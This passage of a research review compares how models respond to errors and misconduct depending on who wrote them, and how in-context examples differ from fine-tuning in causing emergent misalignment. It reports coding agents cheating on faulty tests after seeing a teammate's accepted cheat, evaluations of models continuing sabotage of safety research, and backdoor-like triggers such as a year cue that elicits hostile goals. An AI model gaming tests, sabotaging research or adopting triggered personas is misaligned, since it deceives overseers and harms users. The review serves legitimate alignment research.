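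Şenol's experiment compares results with and without the assistant's replies. Li and colleagues' experiment keeps the assistant turn and changes only its content, to "Acknowledged". Neither experiment shows what would happen if the same words came from somebody else.

### When a clean record does harm

Developers who correct mistakes in an agent's history to keep the model from repeating them can find that this backfires, because correcting the history doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

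Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used tasks such as filling in a weekly plan, where each slot has one right answer. They stopped an agent partway through, after it had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They did this from 319 starting points and counted how many of the next few unfinished slots ended up right. The wrong value was still in the plan every time, and only the history changed:

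| History given to the model | Slots completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| Unchanged, plus an empty note from the user | 50.6% |
| Unchanged, plus a user's note with the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten so that the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The model did worse with the rewritten history than with the unchanged one, even though the rewritten history contained the right value and no longer showed the mistake. Simple copying should have produced the opposite result. The model probably did worse partly because the slot was already filled, so it didn't check the value. That can't be the whole explanation, because about two thirds of the loss came from slots the edit didn't mention, and the researchers don't know why.

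Two rows of the table differ in more than whether the right value came from the user or the agent. The user's note was true and left the mistake visible, while the agent's record was false and hid it. Pakhomov and colleagues say that separating these differences would require a false note from the user and a truthful edit to the agent's record. The record also came from another model, so even the agent's "own" actions were inserted.

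Another experiment varied only the message that an app returned after the agent tried to save something. When nothing had been saved, a message reporting success lowered the rate of finished tasks to 28%, from 45% with a message reporting failure. When the data had been saved, the success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%. The message was a tool's output, so it could steer the agent without being part of the agent's own answers.

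### The same mistake under another label

One study does change the author and keep the words the same. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, inserted a mistake such as 5 × 16 = 96 into a model's written reasoning, then asked the model to check its work and point out anything wrong. In other versions, they also repeated the mistake in a message from the user, in a tool's output or in a block labelled as memory. The table shows how often each model explicitly rejected the mistake in arithmetic problems, with 30 problems in each condition:

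| Model | In its reasoning only | Repeated by the user | Repeated by a tool | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

The label on a repeated mistake seems to explain part, but not all, of the difference in how often models correct it. Repetition also draws attention to a mistake, but when the researchers repeated it inside the model's own reasoning, the correction rate rose by only 7 points, which could be chance. With Qwen2.5-72B, putting the repeated claim between plain tags with no role raised the rate from 17% to 40%, and the memory label raised it to 70%.

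The researchers also tested whether a model would use the wrong number in its final answer. Qwen2.5-72B did so about 83% of the time when the number was in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a user, a tool or memory. This is the clearest evidence that a mistake can influence a model more when it appears in the model's own writing. However, the result comes from a single model, and in the correction experiment models often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

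The result seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that tuned models mostly accepted a false passage more readily when it came from the user. The instructions may explain the difference, since Han and colleagues told the models to answer from the document, whereas Chen and colleagues asked them to check the memory. When Qwen2.5-72B was instead told to treat the memory as true and not verify it, it used the wrong number 70% of the time, up from 3.3%. The type of claim may also matter, because arithmetic is easier to check than which state joined the union first.

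Models trained to reason at length gave mixed results. The increases for gpt-oss-20B were too small to rule out chance, and DeepSeek-R1 caught every mistake in every version. The memory label raised Qwen3-30B's correction rate from 53% to 83%, but repeating the mistake in a user's message or a tool's output made almost no difference. Reasoning may therefore reduce the influence of a model's own past mistakes, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' running totals, but it doesn't always remove the effect of the label. Few of the reasoning models in these tests are recent.

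### Histories that contain misconduct

Safety researchers also test whether a model continues misconduct already in its history. Kirk, Souly and colleagues placed four Claude models, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the history contains earlier reasoning as well as earlier actions. To stop, a model therefore has to abandon what looks like its own plan.

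Wang and colleagues, who built a similar test, explain that it is useful even for a model that generally behaves well, because such a model might slip once and is less likely to drift further if it recognises and corrects the slip. Kirk and colleagues also tested the models without any sabotage in the history. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the difference between the rates with and without sabotage in the history gives a rough idea of what the misconduct adds. To find out whether authorship matters, researchers would also need a version where the model takes over from a different agent and the context makes clear that this agent did the sabotage.

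### Cheating picked up from teammates

Vaid's experiments come close to that version. The coding agents in them could pass a faulty test only by breaking their instructions. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

These agents had not cheated before, so this isn't carry-over. They copied the cheat from another agent's record. Describing the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt didn't make copying more likely, but that description was only text in a file, and a real assistant turn might have had more influence.

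Agents also cheated without seeing others do it. Vaid told some lone agents, in one extra sentence, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that saw an empty team record and weren't given that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. When agents could see six honest teammates failing the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. The agents seem to have responded to what would get their work accepted, and a teammate's cheating showed them how to cheat and suggested that it was allowed.

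An agent's own conduct may matter more for what it does next. The cheating carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, but the effect almost vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% cheated, against 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record). Something in the full conversation kept the cheating going, but it could equally have been the agent's own cheating on the first problem or the teammate's accepted cheat, because the fresh agent saw neither.

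Copying from others also has limits. Vaid planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

A model can therefore repeat a behaviour it didn't produce, at least when the behaviour helps it finish the task. Copying a wrong sum doesn't help it do that, and for wrong sums the label saying who wrote them made a large difference to Qwen2.5-72B. Reckless savings advice is likewise no use to someone who asks about loneliness, so authorship plausibly matters for such advice too. But every experiment here that varied the author tested the model on the same kind of task, not on unrelated questions. A simple way to test both would be to take Sinha and colleagues' running totals, put the same wrong totals in either the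 assistant's turns or a colleague's ledger, and then ask for the next total and for the capital of Australia.

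## Assistant-turn examples compared with training on the same examples

Fine-tuning on bad answers in one domain can make a model misaligned in many others. In Liu and colleagues' role experiment, bad answers in real assistant turns had little such effect unless the user asked the model to continue. Assistant turns are the part of a context most like fine-tuning data, so if the assistant label caused harmful answers to spread, fine-tuning and assistant-turn examples should have similar effects.

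### What training and assistant turns have in common

A typical fine-tuning example for a chat model is a short conversation in the model's own template, with a question in a user message and the desired answer in an assistant turn. A developer can train the model on these conversations or send them as the history of a new conversation, and the answers have the same wording, label and markers either way. Examples pasted into a user's message match fine-tuning examples less closely, because a model commonly learns to read user messages but not to write them.

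Let θ be the model's original weights, θ′ its weights after training on the pairs (q₁, a₁), …, (qₙ, aₙ), and x an unrelated question. The gap in broad spread of a behaviour B is then

G = P(B | x; θ′) − P(B | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, x; θ)

The trained model sees only the new question, while the original model also sees all the examples before it. Putting the examples in assistant turns removes placement as a reason for the gap, but the original model can still predict the fifth reckless answer in a long history from the first four. In training, each question-and-answer pair usually forms its own conversation, so there are no earlier reckless answers to predict from, and only a change in the weights can make a reckless answer more probable.

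### Insecure code in training and in context

The best-known comparison comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Putting up to 256 examples of insecure code in the context had no such effect.

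That result is evidence against placement as an explanation only if the 256 examples were in real assistant turns. If they were in one long user message, putting them in assistant turns might still have worked better. One condition also had more than 20 times as many examples as the other.

Insecure code is a poor choice for this comparison. In Afonin and colleagues' experiments, bad advice in context spread to other subjects, but insecure code didn't. Insecure code also had a weaker effect in training. When Wang et al. fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car repair and other subjects, each subject produced more misalignment than insecure code did. They suspect the difference comes from how they generated the advice.

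The format of the data may also explain part of the null result with 256 examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training examples without changing their content, for instance by turning bad advice about blood donation into a Python function that gave the same wrong answer. On average, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions. The null result may therefore reflect the weaker effect of code as much as any weaker effect of context.

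Examples of bad advice in context can evidently have a large effect, but unlike training, they seem to need a cue to produce it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested three open models fine-tuned to be emergently misaligned and found misaligned answers 6 to 13% of the time on 24 open-ended questions. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate exceeded 45% after eight bad answers in assistant turns and a request to continue. The models and questions differ too much to compare the rates directly.

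### Bird names and German cities

Some harmless datasets change a model's behavior when it is trained on them but not when they are placed in its context. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, models fine-tuned on a small set of outdated 19th-century bird names behaved as if they were living in that century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Models trained to use the German names of cities now in Poland or the Czech Republic behaved as if they were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

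Up to 90 of these examples in context had almost no effect. Berczi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a coherent, well-known character, but that can't be the whole explanation. If training can make the model respond as if it were the 19th century, the model must already have learned something about how people of that time wrote and what they believed.

Training may favour broad changes more than learning from context does. A simple, narrow explanation for a list of old bird names is that the assistant uses old names for birds. This explanation fits equally well when the names are training data, but it may be harder to reach by adjusting weights. Li and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others, which found that training induces broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task. If the same is true of bird names, training would change the whole persona, while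 examples in context would change only the names.

### Training as a change in the starting odds

Berczi and colleagues propose that training and examples in context act on the same quantity, the model's log odds for a persona:

log odds = prior + Δ_training + Δ_context

Training changes how likely a model is to adopt a persona before it sees any examples in context, and the examples then add evidence for or against that persona. To test this, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on 90 facts about Hitler's life and then given contrary examples in context, such as "As an AI, I don't have a physical form". After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the contrary examples recovered 68% of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the examples recovered only 14%.

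A rough check of the formula against these figures assumes that lost alignment is proportional to the rate at which the model identifies as Hitler. Recovering 68% after two passes would then mean lowering that rate from 71% to about 23%, which divides the odds by about 8.3. After five passes, the odds start at 99 to 1, and dividing them by the same amount leaves almost 12 to 1, or a rate of about 92%, which is a recovery of about 7%.

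The observed recovery was twice that, but the prediction is very sensitive to the true rate near 100%. If the true rate after five passes was 98%, the formula predicts a recovery of 13%. Evidence of the same strength can therefore have a large effect on a lightly trained model and a small one on a heavily trained model.

Two other results don't fit a simple sum of effects. With four or eight contrary examples, the model at first identified as Hitler more often after one or two passes of training. The researchers think the question-and-answer format triggered the persona because it resembled the training data, and that the content of the answers weakened the persona only later.

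They also trained a version of GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only when the question had certain tags. Contrary examples with the tags cut the rate at which it identified as Hitler from 60% to zero, while contrary examples without them raised it to 72%. That rise could be chance, since with 100 answers in each condition a difference this large would occur randomly about 7% of the time. But the examples without tags clearly didn't lower the rate, so the model seems to have a separate probability of adopting the persona in each context.

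The bird names are a bigger problem for the formula. A handful of facts about Hitler had as much effect in context as a good deal of training, but the bird names had almost no effect in context. The formula can fit both results only if the effect of an example in context, relative to its effect in training, varies between datasets, so it does little to explain why the gap differs so much between examples.

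### Features of the assistant persona

The fine-tuned models' activations show more directly what training changes. Wang et al. found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in misaligned models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked for features that became less active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most was linked to clear, practical explanations in a tone much like ChatGPT's usual one. Strengthening this feature reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model.

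This "assistant persona" feature is most active at the end of the marker that opens an assistant message, but it is also active on many words of the assistant's messages and slightly active on "you" in a user's message. The marker's position matters for the comparison because the template repeats the marker before each new answer. Earlier assistant turns can affect the feature there only through what the model takes from the text, while training changes the weights that compute the feature.

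Many of the protective features OpenAI identified could restore good behaviour in misaligned models, but weakening them in the original model caused little misalignment. Reckless assistant turns might therefore suppress the assistant persona without making the model harmful. Broad misalignment may also require the toxic persona feature to become more active.

Context can activate that feature without training. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that the feature is most active in ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o on prompts written to make the model take on an abnormal persona, such as the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak. But a jailbreak is an explicit request, and no known study has measured either feature after a series of inserted assistant turns.

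Such a study could also use the measure from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a direction in a model's activations that shows how closely the model is behaving like its default assistant and predicts when it will drift into harmful or bizarre behaviour. The researchers could place the same reckless answers in either a user's message or assistant turns, then take the measurement at the marker before the model's next answer. This could show whether the assistant turns weakened the assistant persona more than the user's message did, even if the model's new answers all stayed harmless.

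### Trained behaviour that needs a cue

Fine-tuning can produce behaviour that appears mainly in contexts resembling the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. When insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But the rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt instructed it to write its answers inside a Python string, as in the training data. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3%.

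Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The cue can also be a topic. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone who was bored on a fishing trip, but gave none to someone who was bored on a road trip. A year can also be the cue. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes a model that adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film when told that the year was 1984, although its training had taught it the opposite behaviour.

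These results make the difference between training on examples and seeing them in context look less sharp. Either way, a model can learn from harmful examples without showing it until a later prompt resembles them. Leaving an answer blank at the end of a pasted transcript may elicit the harmful behavior partly because the format closely matches the demonstrations, whereas a new question about loneliness after several finished turns about savings may not resemble them enough.

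They also weaken null results, including the one with 256 examples of code. Standard questions could have missed misalignment that would have appeared if the model had to answer in Python. Researchers should therefore test assistant-turn examples both with and without cues like this.

OpenAI found that training a model on 120 examples of secure code removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat instead, but the model still misbehaved when the prompt contained code-related cues. Secure code may work better because it has the same format as the harmful data, but OpenAI's test could also have missed misalignment that appears only with such cues.

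### More evidence, or a different kind of change?

The gap might exist simply because training uses more examples and goes over them repeatedly. If so, a model that has learned the behaviour equally well from its context should show equally broad spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide a way to check this. They fine-tuned five open models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured the behaviour there and in other domains. The two rates followed a consistent relationship:

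Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_same)

Here p_same is the rate in the training domain, p_other is the rate in another domain, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to its position on a normal curve. With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.6, a rate of 50% in the training domain would correspond to 16% in the other domain, and 90% would correspond to 41%. Longer training mostly moved the models along the same line.

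Mukherjee and colleagues changed the line itself by choosing which layers to train. For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. How well a model learns a behaviour therefore doesn't fully determine how far the behaviour spreads, even in training.

Researchers could compare examples in context with the line for a trained model. If examples in assistant turns produced the same on-topic adoption as training but fell far below the line on other subjects, the number of examples wouldn't explain the gap. Moving the examples from a user's message to assistant turns should then matter only to the extent that it increases on-topic adoption. Mukherjee and colleagues' other domains were also kinds of advice, so the test would need to add questions on less closely related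 subjects.

Some evidence counts against a simple lack of examples as the explanation. Adding more demonstrations eventually made Gemini 3.1 Pro less misaligned. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on as much data about a historical character as they had used to produce emergent misalignment. The character training changed the models' internal representation of truth much less than the misalignment training did, so the content of the examples matters as well as their number.

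### A lasting change in the default persona

Training might instead spread a behaviour further because it changes the model's default persona. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by fine-tuning 120 versions of two small open models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tasks. Each version learned its behaviour under one of 15 system prompts. The behaviour usually spread further to other system prompts when the model's activations under the training prompt were close to its default activations.

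Every answer in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was an assistant turn, yet some behaviours spread widely to other system prompts and others stayed with their own. Even in training, then, placement alone doesn't determine how far a behaviour spreads. But the experiment didn't measure spread between topics, such as from savings advice to loneliness.

They also replaced some of the fine-tuned models' activations with those from before training. This tended to weaken the behaviour most at the marker that opens the assistant's answer when the behaviour had spread widely, but had more effect at the system prompt when it had stayed narrow. This fits OpenAI's finding that the assistant persona feature is strongest at the same marker.

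Zhao and colleagues found further support by adding a penalty during training for changing a reference persona's responses. In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every system prompt they tested, while the models kept their gains in accuracy. A smaller analysis, *Persona corruption and role miscasting*, found that the assistant role often shifted more than other roles in emergently misaligned models. But a model that stayed aligned after fine-tuning also shifted, so a shift by itself doesn't imply misalignment.

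If this explanation is right, moving examples into assistant turns should leave most of the gap between in-context examples and training, because the weights behind the default persona stay the same. But a large change in behaviour doesn't always require new weights. In *Personascope*, Berczi and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how far GPT-4.1's values shifted when it took on the persona of Voldemort. The shift was 0.09 after 32 examples in context, 0.41 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.64 with a system prompt.

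The size of the shift depended on the wording of that system prompt. "You are Lord Voldemort" alone produced a shift of only 0.18, and the larger shifts came from prompts that also included an instruction to stay in character. Fine-tuning with tags produced a shift of 0.09 even when the tags were present, no larger than the shift from the examples in context. Training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large shift in values.

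### Knowing that the examples are examples

A model that reads eight reckless answers in a row can treat them as a demonstration of a role to play. In training, it never sees the examples together, so it has no comparable reason to treat the behaviour as a role. This would explain why examples in context can have strong effects that are easy to reverse. For example, one line about safety stopped nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's misaligned answers. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request, it still accepted 26.2% of them after a system prompt told it to refuse. These results fit the explanation, although they come from different models and tasks.

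Sturgeon and colleagues found a related difference in how models represent truth. They trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements using a model's activations, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In Llama 3.3 70B, emergent misalignment raised the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. The misaligned model also defended false claims 56% of the time when challenged.

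Examples in context could make the same model speak as a historical figure with little change in what it represented as true. But fine-tuning on a historical figure also had little effect on this. The model represented the figure's false beliefs as only 0.05 more true, and it defended them 14% of the time. The difference from the misaligned models may therefore come from the content, since the examples in context were biographical facts, while the misaligned models had learned from bad medical advice.

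The three explanations make different predictions about placement:

| Explanation of the gap | Effect of moving examples into assistant turns | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training supplies more evidence | Spread rises only as far as on-topic adoption does | Equal on-topic adoption, but much less spread than after training |
| Training changes the default persona | Most of the gap remains | Assistant turns spread as far as training, without a cue |
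| The model recognises a demonstration | The gap narrows if the turns look like an ordinary conversation | Hiding the demonstration makes no difference |

Liu and colleagues' results fit poorly with the simplest form of the last explanation. A pasted transcript with an open slot is clearly a demonstration, yet the behaviour in it spread much further than behaviour in real assistant turns without a request. Recognising a demonstration may make a change shallower without making it rarer. To test this, researchers could put the bad medical advice from the training data into a user's message and into assistant turns, add the same cue to both, and compare the truth probe's readings with those from the fine-tuned model. If the assistant turns produced answers as misaligned as the fine-tuned model's but left the readings unchanged, then putting the examples in the same place as in training would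 have reproduced the trained model's behaviour without the deeper change.
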